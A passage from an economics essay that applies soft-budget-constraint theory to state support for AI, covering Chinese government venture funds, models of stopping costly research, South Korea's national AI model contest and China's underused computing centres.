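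Of the reforms they reviewed, selling firms to outside investors had the largest effect everywhere, followed by hardening budgets in the former Soviet countries and by competition in Eastern Europe. Selling firms to their own workers had no benefit in Eastern Europe and did harm in the former Soviet countries. Firms owned by foreign companies, investment funds or other large shareholders restructured more than ten times as much as firms owned by many small shareholders. State shareholdings in partly privatised firms worked surprisingly well, although the airline study suggests that selling only part of a firm changes little.

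In Mongolia, privatisation reduced the share of firms with soft budgets from 78% to 23%, according to the survey of managers described earlier. Part of what looks like an effect of ownership may therefore be an effect of harder budgets. If so, a government could get some of the benefits of a sale by hardening the firm's budget without selling it. However, three researchers who studied the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland concluded that those governments could commit to hard budgets only by selling their firms.

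Hard budgets also have limits. Coricelli and Djankov, in *Hardened Budgets and Enterprise Restructuring*, studied more than 4,000 Romanian firms from 1992 to 1995 and found that hard budgets made firms cut staff. In their model, a firm also needs outside money to do more than cut costs. Cutting costs may be most of what an overstaffed steel firm needs to do, but an AI company that can't raise money for new chips will fall behind however frugal it is.

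### Government venture funds for AI

A state can supply that money without owning the company. China's central and local governments run venture capital funds, which buy shares in young private firms. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares the AI investments of these funds with those of private funds. The government funds spread their money over more of the country and chose firms with weaker early signs of success. After the investment, those firms grew faster than the ones private funds had backed.

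Of the AI firms that received both government and private investment, 71% got the government's first, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. Private investors were especially likely to follow when a government fund from the firm's home region had invested despite weak early signs. One interpretation is that local officials know things about local firms that distant investors do not, and that their investment reveals some of that knowledge.

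This is the best evidence that state support can work in AI, but it may not apply to other countries. Beraja and colleagues link their results to the difficulty Chinese firms and investors have in moving and getting information. A government fund would add less where private investors already search widely. The firms also started with less software, which makes fast growth easier. According to SCCEI's summary, it is still unclear whether the gains justify the cost.

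Private investment that follows government money could either harden or soften these firms' budgets. If private investors judge each firm for themselves, a weak one may fail to raise a second round, much as a slow project fails when its first lender has no money left. If they invest because they expect the government to keep a firm alive, its managers have reason to expect this too. Researchers could test this by comparing how often firms with government money and similar firms with only private money close after bad results.

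### What carries over to AI

The weak use of capital matters most for AI because chips lose value quickly, so a capital gap that an old state firm could survive for decades can make an AI company fail. Suppose that a private company with $300 million of chips adds $100 million of value a year before paying wages. A state company as productive with its capital as the Chinese firms that the state kept would add $47 million. If the chips last five years, they lose $60 million of value a year. The private company then has $40 million left for wages and profit, while the state company has lost $13 million before paying wages. If the $300 million had bought a steel mill that lasted 25 years, the mill would lose only $12 million of value a year, and the state company would have $35 million left.

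New state companies may do better. Those founded in China after 1998 got about three-quarters as much from their capital as established private firms and slightly more from their workers. At that level, the state company in the example would have $15 million left for wages, less than half of what the private one had. Saudi Arabia's Humain and other young state AI companies are more like this group than like the old industrial firms.

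Chinese state firms' largest gains will be harder to repeat in AI. Much of their improvement came from employing fewer people, and data centres already employ few. An AI company is more likely to have trouble keeping staff, because engineers can move to a private rival. Some state firms have managed to pay for performance. When Chinese state firms gave managers stronger incentives in the 1980s, profitability rose by 7.3 percentage points and the managers' pay by 37%, according to one of the studies that Djankov and Murrell review. But those firms had no comparable private rivals bidding for their staff, and whether a government would let a state AI company match its rivals' pay is a political question.

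Competition helps most when a firm has some chance of catching up. Djankov and Murrell report that firms in highly competitive industries were typically 20–30% more productive than monopolies. But in Romania, stronger competition from imports reduced productivity, especially at state-owned firms, and the researchers concluded that the technology gap with foreign rivals may have been too wide. A national AI company far behind the leading American and Chinese developers might respond the same way. It could be more productive at services where foreign companies have a smaller lead, such as adapting existing models for local use.

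AI research also resembles exploration more than steelmaking, since nobody knows in advance which attempt will succeed. Jonathan Karpoff compared 35 government and 57 private expeditions to the Arctic between 1818 and 1909. Private expeditions made most of the major discoveries, and government ones suffered most of the tragedies. If governments had just taken bigger risks, they should also have made more discoveries. Karpoff concluded that private expeditions did better because their incentives suited the task better. Polar voyages are limited evidence about AI, but Karpoff's study is one of the few direct comparisons of public and private exploration.

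Governments will also have trouble telling how well their AI companies are doing. Chen and colleagues found that Chinese state firms reported more patents and revenue from new products than their productivity would suggest, and suspect that the firms were partly responding to official targets. A ministry that judged its AI company by patents or benchmark scores would probably get more patents or higher scores, but might still not know whether customers would pay for the model.

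## Choosing and stopping AI research projects

A government that funds AI research has to choose projects before anyone knows what they will cost. In the refinancing model, the manager knows from the start that a project is slow and hides it, but researchers often know no more than their funder at first. The waste therefore comes later, when they discover that a project will be expensive and nobody stops it. Qian and Xu (1998) modelled this situation in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, and their model helps explain why centrally planned economies were poor at innovation.

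### Finding out halfway

A project in the model has two or three stages, as Maskin and Xu set it out. Research costs *I*₁, and during it the researchers learn whether their project will be cheap or costly to finish. The funder doesn't learn this yet. Development costs *I*₂. A cheap project is then complete and will be worth *R* with probability *p*, or *pR* on average. A costly project is worth nothing unless the funder pays for an extra stage, *I*₃, after which it has the same chance of success. Cheap projects are worth funding, because *pR* exceeds *I*₁ + *I*₂. For costly ones,

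*I*₃ < *pR* < *I*₁ + *I*₂ + *I*₃.

The right-hand side means that a costly project loses money overall. The left-hand side means that its last stage makes money.

Suppose a ministry funds teams to build AI models. Each project needs $100 million for research and $300 million for development, and some need an extra stage that costs another $400 million. A finished model is worth $600 million on average, so a project gains $200 million without the extra stage and loses $200 million with it. But the ministry has already spent $400 million by the time it learns that a project needs the extra stage. Stopping then would lose all $400 million. Spending another $400 million to finish would bring back $600 million and reduce the loss to $200 million, so the ministry pays for the extra stage.

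The right time to stop a costly project is after the research stage, when only $100 million has been spent and finishing would take another $700 million. But only the researchers know that the project is costly, and they want to finish it. They expect the ministry to pay for the extra stage, so they keep quiet. If they expected it to refuse, they would gain nothing by continuing and would stop the project themselves.

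With six cheap projects and four costly ones, the ministry gains $400 million in total ($1.2 billion less $800 million). If the researchers believed their funder would refuse the extra stage, the funder would lose only $100 million on each costly project and gain $800 million in total.

A funder that can refuse further money to costly projects can also invest in riskier fields. The ministry breaks even when half of its projects are costly, while the stricter funder breaks even when two-thirds are. In a new field where 60% of projects turn out costly, the stricter funder would still make money and the ministry would lose it.

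Even the ministry will stop a project if the extra stage costs more than $600 million, so only very large overruns lead to closure, as at Wuhan Hongxin.

### Committees instead of closures

A state that can't stop costly projects has a strong reason to try to spot them in advance. It can consult experts and hold committee meetings before it releases any money. Funders who can stop projects need committees less, because paying for the research stage gives them better information at a modest cost.

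The table extends the example. Each committee review of a proposal costs $10 million, and the committee judges correctly 90% of the time in a well-understood field and 70% in a new one. Each figure is the total gain from ten proposals, six cheap and four costly.

| | No committee | Committee, well-understood field | Committee, new field |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that can't stop projects | $400 million | $900 million | $500 million |
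| Funders who can stop projects | $800 million | $940 million | $620 million |

In the well-understood field, the state and the other funders both use a committee, and the state does almost as well, trailing by $40 million. In the new field, the state still needs its committee, which rejects nearly a third of the good proposals and approves nearly a third of the bad ones. The other funders do better without a committee there, and their lead grows to $300 million.

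These figures leave out delay, which Qian and Xu count as a separate cost of bureaucracy. If a review lasted a year and an AI model lost a tenth of its value in that time, the state's gain in the well-understood field would fall from $900 million to about $550 million. An AI model would probably lose more than a tenth of its value in a year.

A state that has to finish whatever it starts will start fewer projects. The paper *Innovation and financial constraints centralised and decentralised economies* draws this conclusion and gives the failure of the computer industry in centralised economies as an example. If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 83% with five attempts and 51% with two.

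### Why independent funders can stop

In Huang and Xu's model, several funders refuse a payment that would be profitable for them as a group because they can't agree on how to continue the project. Having several funders doesn't by itself explain the refusal.

Suppose two funders have paid for the first two stages and the project turns out to be costly. They can train the model for longer (plan A) or start again with better data (plan B). Each funder has private information, represented by a number, *s*₁ for funder 1 and *s*₂ for funder 2. Plan A is better if *s*₁ is larger than *s*₂, and plan B is better otherwise. But the funders have arranged their shares so that funder 1 gains more from plan B the larger *s*₁ is, and funder 2 gains more from plan A the larger *s*₂ is. Each funder's incentive to misreport therefore grows with its own number. No set of rules or side payments can both get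 honest reports and always pick the better plan.

They could choose a plan by tossing a coin. If the right plan is worth $600 million and the wrong one $100 million, the average is $350 million, less than the $400 million that the extra stage costs, so they close the project. A single owner with both pieces of information would choose the right plan and pay for the extra stage. Researchers can foresee the closure and stop after the first stage. The arrangement fails if the wrong plan is worth more than $200 million, because the average value then exceeds the cost of the extra stage.

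The funders must be independent for this to work. A government can order two of its ministries, or a ministry and a state bank, to share what they know. For this reason, *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2020) treats all the state firms of a socialist economy as divisions of a single firm. It applies the same argument to large private companies, which often leave their most uncertain research to small firms that they fund jointly with others.

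Guo and colleagues tested the idea on drug companies and found that those with more research alliances with independent firms invented more of the new drugs that American regulators approved. Companies with better scientists may attract more partners, so the link doesn't prove that alliances cause the inventions. They also cite Kornai's list of 87 revolutionary innovations made while the Soviet Union existed, of which capitalist economies produced 86. Kornai chose the list himself, and capitalist economies had more money and other advantages, but these factors seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

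### Soviet aircraft and Soviet computers

Qian and Xu's theory implies that a state should do well in fields where scientists already understand the basic principles and badly where they don't. Maskin and Xu think the Soviet record fits the theory well. Aerospace engineers understood the relevant physics from the start, and the Soviet aerospace industry succeeded. Qian and Xu also count nuclear technology as a success. Computer science was still new when Soviet engineers built their first machines, and the Soviet computer industry fell behind. In the late 1960s Soviet planners gave up on developing their own mainframe family and copied IBM's System/360.

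The comparison covers only a few industries, which differed in other ways. Aerospace and nuclear weapons had priority for money and talent, and Harrison, a historian of the Soviet economy, finds that the whole defence industry stayed close to the global forefront. Aerospace technology was also less settled than the theory requires. In the early 1930s engineers still lacked the heat-resistant alloys and fuels needed for jet engines and large rockets, and the first jet aircraft did not fly until 1939.

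A failed Soviet effort to power aircraft with steam turbines tests the theory more closely. Harrison (2001), in *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure*, used military and industrial archives to trace the effort from 1932 to 1939. Ships and power stations already used such turbines, but nobody had made one light enough to fly. The state ran eleven major projects at eleven research establishments, about as many projects as the rest of the world combined. Officials funded a project more readily once they had spent money on it, as the theory predicts. But they also sometimes tightened budgets, and in 1939 they ended the effort, a decision that Harrison calls timely.

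The Soviet state, then, did stop projects, despite its reputation for never doing so, and it had run many in parallel. The air force, the civil aviation authority, the Academy of Sciences, and the aircraft and electricity industries had all funded the work, and they may have behaved a little like independent funders even though one government stood above them. The approaching war also gave Soviet leaders better uses for their engineers, the effect Berglof and Roland describe when good new projects compete with bad old ones. Whatever the reason, a state can stop research without private owners, though these projects took up to seven years to end.

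### Which kind of science AI is

AI projects differ in how predictable their results are. Building a computing cluster is ordinary engineering, and a committee can compare the bids. Training a language model with published methods is less certain, but teams can use smaller runs to estimate how a bigger one will perform. Finding a new method is research, in which most attempts fail and experts disagree about which will work.

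A state can therefore expect reasonable success at reproducing last year's models and less at inventing new ones, but a reproduced model loses its value quickly. "Today's frontier and next year's frontier are different," Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University in South Korea, told Lee (2026) in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. A target that seems like safe engineering when a ministry sets it can be out of date before the model is finished.

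### Models built with state money

The models that public bodies have built so far fit this division fairly well. In September 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released Falcon 180B, then among the strongest open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download). Training took about 7 million chip-hours, which at an assumed $2 an hour comes to $14 million. That is a small sum for a government, although it leaves out salaries and failed experiments. Falcon applied known training methods at large scale, and private companies soon released stronger models.

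Abu Dhabi's AI university and the technology group G42 released the first K2 Think in September 2025. They built it by adapting an open-weight model from Alibaba, a private Chinese company. This cost less than training a model from scratch and left the most expensive research to Alibaba.

Switzerland's two federal technical universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus the same month. They aimed to make it open, publishing the training data and methods as well as the model, and to have it cover more than a thousand languages. Companies neglect these aims, so the model's rank against commercial ones is a poor measure of its worth. Sitaraman and Parek warn that publicly funded research networks of this kind would need massive scale and coordination to compete with private companies for talent and resources.

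By August 2026 the best model from outside the United States and China was the South Korean model Motif 3, according to South Korea's science ministry. It scored 47 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and ranked tenth in the world. Falcon, K2 and Apertus all scored lower on the index. Motif, a private start-up, built the model with the help of state-funded chips.

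China's state telecoms firms have trained their own large models. In 2024, China Telecom announced one with more than 100 billion parameters, trained entirely on Chinese chips. Its main achievement was to show that the chips could be used to train a model of that size. *National Model Project Splits into Two Tracks* (Park, 2026) reports that in October 2026 South Korea's ministry set itself a new goal of beating open models from Chinese developers including Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Neither is a state-owned enterprise. Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong, and Moonshot grew with venture capital. DeepSeek, the other Chinese developer best known abroad, came out of its founder's hedge fund.

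China's leading developers also have ties to the state. Sitaraman and Parek note that the government has significant influence over many of the country's large technology firms, and city governments' funds have bought shares in some developers, such as Zhipu AI. But these companies had to persuade investors who could have refused, while a telecoms firm could pay for its model out of phone bills. Chinese state firms had more money and easy access to the same published research, so their weaker results are some evidence for Qian and Xu's argument. The evidence is weak because the telecoms firms may never have wanted to lead, and may only need a model that answers customers' calls cheaply.

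### Cutting teams at every round

Governments that want to be able to stop projects without giving up control can use staged funding, which releases money in rounds and drops some recipients at each one. Venture capital investors do much the same. Having several teams compete makes it easier for a state to refuse further funding, even if it remains the only funder.

In the earlier example, a finished model was worth $600 million, so the ministry always paid the extra $400 million. If two teams reach the end of development with costly projects, the ministry will still pay to finish one. A second national model would add much less, perhaps $100 million, so the ministry would lose $300 million by finishing it and refuses. Refusing is in its own interest, so it doesn't need to make a promise or build a reputation. A team with a costly project therefore has at best an even chance of rescue, and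 less if a rival has a cheap project.

A contest requires the ministry to pay for research and development twice. It also compares teams only with each other, so if all of them are doing badly, one still wins and the ministry pays for a project it should have stopped.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea has run the largest test of this method for AI models. In June 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The entrants were private companies, and the state mainly contributed access to chips.

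According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the plan was to cut the field from five teams to four, then three, then two, in rounds of about six months. The two winners would be chosen at the end of 2026 and receive more resources throughout 2027. The ministry kept to the principle of cutting teams but changed the details as it went.

| Date | Decision | Teams left |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Ministry chooses LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI | 5 |
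| January 2026 | Ministry cuts Naver Cloud and NC AI | 3 |
| Early 2026 | Ministry admits Motif Technologies | 4 |
| August 2026 | Ministry cuts Motif | 3 |
| February 2027 | Ministry plans to choose two finalists | 2 |

NC AI came last in the first round, so the original rules would have eliminated only that company. The ministry also disqualified Naver, one of South Korea's largest internet companies, for using parts of an Alibaba model to process images and sound. Naver argued that these parts were separate from the language model it had built itself. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the evaluators didn't consider its explanation.

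With one place to fill, the ministry invited new applicants and let the two losers, Naver Cloud and NC AI, try again. DigitalToday reported that both declined, as did Kakao, which had lost in the original selection. Many in the industry thought the risks of a second attempt outweighed the benefits, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). The place went to Motif, which had also lost in the original selection.

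In the second round the ministry gave up to 40 points for benchmarks (standard tests of a model's ability), 35 for expert judgement and 25 for user ratings. The gap between first and last was only 4 points on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert judgement and 5 on user ratings, and a different team led each category (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry cut Motif, which came last overall.

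Motif had the best result on the Artificial Analysis index, with 47 points against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. It objected to its elimination to see the detailed scores and learn how the experts had reached their scores, rather than to regain its place. One of its complaints was that the index counted for 25 of the 100 points, so its 16-point lead over LG shrank to about 4 (Lee 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Motif also asked whether users had known whose model they were rating. The ministry replied that it had agreed the criteria with the companies beforehand, and that it cared about practical use as well as raw performance.

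Some people had suspected teams of tuning their models to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about this, and it found no sign of systematic memorisation (An, 2026, *120 Billion Won in GPU Support for Three "National AI" Teams*). A panel of 185 members of the public also rated the models, but its scores did not change the outcome. The ministry dismissed Motif's objection on 10 September (Kim, 2026, *Motif's Objection Dismissed*).

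Motif's record raises doubts about selection by committee. The ministry's first panel rejected the company in 2025, but a year later Motif had the highest-scoring model in the contest on an outside measure. Yoo (2026) notes in *Motif Reverses Course Nine Days After Accepting Defeat* that it built the model after joining, with only one round of state support. The ministry may still have been right that Motif's model was less useful in practice. But the original panel had misjudged at least what Motif could build, which became clear only because a place in the contest fell vacant.

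The contest has been cheap. Herald Economy's *Rethinking the National Model Project After Spending 200 Billion Won* (2026) puts the spending by late September at about $150 million. In the third round each team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for six months, which would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent. The contest has produced four models that scored 31 or more on the index, along with more trained engineers. SemiAnalysis takes the results as a sign that training a decent model from scratch may cost less than most people think. That fits the view that a state can fund work when the method is already known.

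The contest has not reached its target of 95%. The ministry's second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said in August that the gap with the world's best models had narrowed since the first round. But the government now accepts that its original goal has become harder to reach, and cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a sign of how fast the leading models are improving. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, doubted whether a contest designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI trends change every three to six months. At that pace, trends would change once or twice during each six-month round.

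### Were the cuts credible?

The ministry removed more teams than it had announced, including a famous one, and no team that it cut has come back. Ryu refused to offer Motif any help beyond the programmes open to everyone. The best evidence that companies took the threat seriously is that Naver, NC AI and Kakao refused to apply again. They had a chance of free chips, but judged that a second public failure would hurt them more than the chips would help. In the models, a manager must lose something when a funder abandons the project, and here the loss was reputation. One industry official had worried from the start that people would think the eliminated companies lacked technical ability, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

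Inviting the losing teams to reapply weakened the threat of elimination. If Naver had accepted, the ministry might have been funding its team within weeks of disqualifying it. Naver declined, so nobody knows whether the ministry would have taken it back.

Some losers did get state support elsewhere. In September 2026 the ministry chose a group led by Naver Cloud to build a cybersecurity model, with up to 256 B200 chips for ten months (The Korea Times, 2026). That is a bit over 40% of the computing time that each remaining contestant gets in the third round. Kakao and the telecoms company KT, which had lost in the original selection, won places in a scheme to give all Koreans free AI services (Nam, 2026). This isn't a rescue by the usual definition, because the ministry picked three groups from six applicants and is buying a different service. But a manager could still conclude that a big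 technology company that loses one state contest can expect to win another.

These companies would also have survived without the state. Naver and LG can pay for AI research with money from their other businesses, so a cut takes away their free chips but doesn't force them to stop. The contest put firmer limits on the state's commitment to particular projects but did little to harden the firms' own budget constraints, except perhaps for a start-up such as Motif.

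The government found it much harder to stop the programme than to drop a team. In September 2026, as the programme fell behind its target, the ministry reviewed whether to hold the final round. Days later it decided to finish the contest and add a separate project for frontier models, the most capable ones. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), more than twenty times what it had spent on the contest. Of this, 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won would pay for training data, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*.

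The new project will hold its own selection and won't admit the finalists automatically, so it isn't the same as refinancing the old one. Ryu told An (2026), in *Vice Minister Ryu: National Model Project Will Continue*, that companies outside the contest, including start-ups, must have a fair chance. But he also said the two finalists had legitimate expectations, and that the ministry was considering how much of an advantage to give them. It hasn't decided whether they will get the support in 2027 that the original plan promised. A contest motivates teams through its prize as well as the threat of elimination, and teams that doubt the prize will put less of their own money into the next one. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, wonders whether the contest still has a purpose, since companies and public offices would prefer a frontier model once one existed.

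The frontier project lacks much of what made the cuts possible. Ryu said companies and experts agreed that South Korea could not catch up by dividing its chips among competing teams. They may well be right, because one large training run can do things that five small ones can't. But if the ministry backs a single company, it will have no rival to turn to when that company asks for more support. The state would also be a shareholder, and Ryu describes the model as a strategic asset for national security.

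The plan includes two safeguards. The state-owned Korea Development Bank has to review the investment before the money goes out, which is screening by committee. Private investors also have to match the state's contribution, which comes closer to Huang and Xu's independent funders, provided the investors risk their own money, know things the ministry doesn't, and are free to refuse a second round. If they are mainly the chosen company's parent group, or invest because they expect the state to protect them, the matching rule will bring in more money without making the project easier to stop.

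## Publicly financed computing centres

Building a computing cluster is ordinary engineering, so Qian and Xu's theory implies that states should manage it well. China's local governments and state firms did build quickly, but many of their centres then found few customers. Governments in Europe and Britain have slowly built a few machines, and researchers compete for time on them. Comparing these cases helps separate the effects of public ownership from those of how governments decide what to build.

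### China's building boom

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Chinese companies rushed to stockpile AI chips. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* reports that companies and local governments announced more than 500 data-centre projects between late 2023 and early 2024. They had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), a summary of Caiwei Chen's investigation for MIT Technology Review.

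Reuters (2025) found from government procurement documents that state investment in these centres rose from just over 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. The true total was larger, because state-owned telecoms companies and private investors were also paying for centres, as Che (2024) reported in *Tech war*. The state planning agency put the cost of "Eastern Data, Western Computing", the programme for moving data centres west, at up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion).

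Beijing wanted computing power that American export controls couldn't cut off. In 2023 the industry ministry (MIIT) issued its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set national targets for each year to 2025. Local officials then needed something to show their superiors, and 赛格大道 (2026), in *全国500座智算中心*, argues that a computing centre suited them unusually well because it has a price, a number of racks and an opening ceremony. Superiors judge a city by how much it has invested and built, so it can do well by those measures even if the building is empty. A company running a centre cares instead about the chip-hours it sells and what each one costs.

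Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 mention AI in their latest five-year plans. Even Jixi, a coal-mining city in the far north-east, signed a deal in May 2024 for a data centre costing 14 billion yuan, and Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned one for 1.5 billion. Local governments offered subsidies, cheaper rent, tax relief and housing support, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. Shaanxi, which Beijing had not chosen as a hub for its western programme, built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one.

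A project manager at a server supplier told Reuters that investors and local governments ignored real demand because they expected government bodies and state firms to buy the computing time. If so, those investors and local governments had a soft budget constraint in the strict sense. This is only one person's account, but a director at the State Information Centre, a government research body, had warned in April 2024 that many places were building to suit their suppliers' sales plans.

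### How much stood idle

The most quoted claim is that 80% of the capacity is idle. It comes from Chinese news outlets, which reported that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. Chen's article brought it to foreign readers in March 2025. By 2026 a JPMorgan report was repeating a much broader version, that up to 80% of China's data centres might be idle. 心智观察所 (2026), in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题*, objects that the broader version lumps AI centres together with web hosting, ordinary cloud computing and supercomputers. Nobody appears to have published a survey supporting either version.

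Centres use an estimated 20–30% of their capacity, according to four unnamed people who spoke to Reuters in July 2025. Inspur, a large server maker, has calculated an average of about 30%. According to 赛格大道, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, counted about 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025, of which 1.4 billion (37%) were used.

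CAICT's count can't cover the whole country. Its 3.8 billion chip-hours equal about 430,000 chips running around the clock for a year, but Chinese buyers took more than 2.7 million AI accelerators in 2024 alone, according to figures in CAICT's 2025 report on AI computing centres. The 37% probably covers only centres that rent out their capacity and leaves out most of large companies' own machines. That would explain how Alibaba's chief executive could say in 2026 that hardly any chip in its cloud was idle.

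"Use" also has several meanings. Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, described a 1,000-chip centre in a western city that had filled less than half its racks and kept the installed servers less than 30% busy. Its rate of use could be reported as under 50%, under 30% or, multiplying the two, under 15%. According to CAICT, even a well-run cluster reaches only 40–50% of its chips' theoretical speed when training a model. The centres built for rent probably left well over half their capacity unused in 2025, but the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

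### Why cities built too much

Qian and Roland's model of competing local governments, which Maskin and Xu summarise, helps to explain the boom. In the model, the manager of a loss-making state firm could make it profitable by reorganising it, but finds this unpleasant and does it only if the firm would otherwise go bankrupt. The government can either rescue the firm or spend the money on infrastructure, which attracts private capital.

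Suppose rescuing a failing firm costs 100 million yuan and saves jobs that the government values at 130 million. The same money spent on infrastructure would be worth 110 million to the country. A central government would choose the rescue, and the firm's manager, expecting it, changes nothing. A city government also counts the companies that its new infrastructure would draw away from other cities. If they are worth 60 million to the city, the infrastructure is worth 170 million, and the city would let the firm fail. The manager expects this and reorganises the firm.

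But the other cities lose that 60 million. Each city keeps building until spending another 100 million yuan brings it only 100 million in benefits, and by then the country gains just 40 million from the same spending. Competition between cities therefore hardens the budget constraint on old steel mills, but it also leads cities to waste money on roads and industrial parks. In 2023 and 2024 cities also used computing centres to attract AI companies, so competition pushed them to spend more on those too.

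The record in China was probably worse than the model predicts. In the model, cities build because they expect companies to come, but an official who is promoted for building gains even if no companies come. Chinese cities can also borrow through local government financing vehicles, city-owned companies whose debts stay off the city's budget. A city with enough credit can therefore build a new centre and rescue an old one.

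Hundreds of cities with idle centres also share an interest in being rescued. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Enrico Perotti in which firms sell on credit to customers who can't pay. Once enough firms are in trouble, they all expect the government to help, and even those that could reform hold out for a collective bailout. Similarly, several hundred local governments with empty data centres have more influence in Beijing than a single county does.

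### Old chips in remote places

An empty computing centre loses value much faster than an empty office block. Suppose a city spends 150 million yuan on a 1,000-chip centre that costs 30 million a year to run. (The western centre that Science and Technology Daily described costs slightly more.) If customers rent all of it, it earns 120 million yuan in the first year, and rents fall by 30% a year as better chips arrive. In the fifth year the rent would no longer cover the running costs, so the centre closes after four. The table gives the totals in millions of yuan.

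| | Rent | Running costs | Profit after the cost of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full from the start | 304 | 120 | 34 |
| Empty for a year, then full | 184 | 120 | −86 |
| 30% full for four years | 91 | 120 | −179 |

One empty year costs the centre 39% of all the rent it could ever have earned. In the bottom row, the city would do better to close the centre after the first year, at a loss of 144 million before selling the chips. A city that keeps it open for the other three years pays another 35 million to avoid admitting the mistake.

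Rents at first fell more sharply than assumed. Chen reported that the monthly rent for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips had dropped from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000.

Sixth Tone compares the idle centres to the optical fibre that American companies laid in the 1990s. As much as 85–95% of it went unused after the dot-com crash, and it later carried traffic for Google and Netflix. Fibre stays useful for decades, so its owners could wait for demand to recover. A data centre's owner can wait only if demand grows fast enough to keep rents up. If rents in the example had stayed at 120 million yuan a year, the centre that stood empty for a year would have made a profit of 90 million yuan.

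Cheap electricity in the west offsets very little of this. According to The Strategist, solar power there can cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, against up to 0.43 in parts of the east. An AI chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly a kilowatt, so a western centre saves at most about 0.24 yuan an hour on each chip. Eight chips rent for 75,000 yuan a month, or about 13 yuan per chip-hour, so a remote centre that has to cut its rent by 2% to find customers loses the entire saving.

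Remote centres suit training, because users aren't waiting for an instant answer. Many local governments planned their centres for training in 2023 and 2024, but demand then changed. Sixth Tone reports that 144 companies registered large language models in 2024 and that only about 10% of them were still investing in large-scale training a year or so later. The rest adapt existing models or just run them, which works better near the users. Those still training large models need more than 10,000 good chips in one place, and most local centres are far smaller.

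### Who paid for the empty centres

Much of the cost fell on local government financing vehicles, which were already deep in debt, according to 赛格大道. Guizhou, one of the western programme's showpieces, has not made a profit on its data centres despite heavy subsidies. Private investors lost money too. At one centre in Guangzhou, work stopped in early 2026 when the company involved ran out of cash and its shareholders had not paid in the money they had promised.

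Governments also reduced the centres' losses less visibly. Many cities give companies "compute vouchers" that cover part of the cost of renting AI chips, which brings customers to the centres without paying their owners directly. In November 2025 China began to subsidise up to half the electricity bills of data centres that use domestic chips. Those chips need more power for the same work, so the subsidy partly compensates centres for a burden the state imposed, but it also keeps weak centres open.

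Some budget constraints turned out to be hard. Reuters found only 11 cancelled projects in 2023 but more than 100 in the following 18 months. Local governments could evidently stop projects, at least when they doubted that they would recover the money.

### New limits and new demand

Beijing tightened the rules in 2025. The state planning agency reviewed the whole sector, barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects, and applied stricter checks to projects planned after 20 March. One person familiar with its plans told Reuters that new projects would need a signed purchase agreement and a minimum rate of use. Beijing also restated that data centres should use at least 60% of their capacity, and said that cities should not build another large centre if existing ones ran below 50%. According to The Strategist, Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province had to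 develop industries in AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

Construction still sped up. China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). 赛格大道 counts more than 500 AI centres in operation and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. The new capacity is at least more concentrated. The programme's eight hubs and three zones with good power supply hold more than 85% of the national total, according to TMTPost's *截至7月底中国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026).

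Demand has grown faster still. Xinhua reported that Chinese users' daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. Tencent's cloud chief, Dowson Tong, told China Securities Journal (2026) that the company never had quite enough computing power. In 2025 Tencent spent less than it planned because it couldn't get the chips.

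The shortage of advanced chips hasn't filled the idle centres. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports that while customers can't get enough advanced chips, older and weaker ones are underused because of incompatible software and poor matching of supply with demand. An executive at a Shanghai network company said in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time." Some places with cheap power have no customers, and customers want large clusters at some times and a few chips at others. The western centres that did fill up, such as those in Ulanqab, are both cheap to run and close to Beijing.

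The government's remedy is a national network that sells spare capacity. In 2025 the industry ministry began working with the three state telecoms companies to connect data centres, and a CAICT engineer said the aim was to link public computing power nationwide by 2028. By the end of July 2026, 59% of China's AI capacity was on a national platform for monitoring and scheduling. An executive told China Securities Journal that leasing a fast line between regions now costs 200,000–300,000 yuan a year, down from more than a million.

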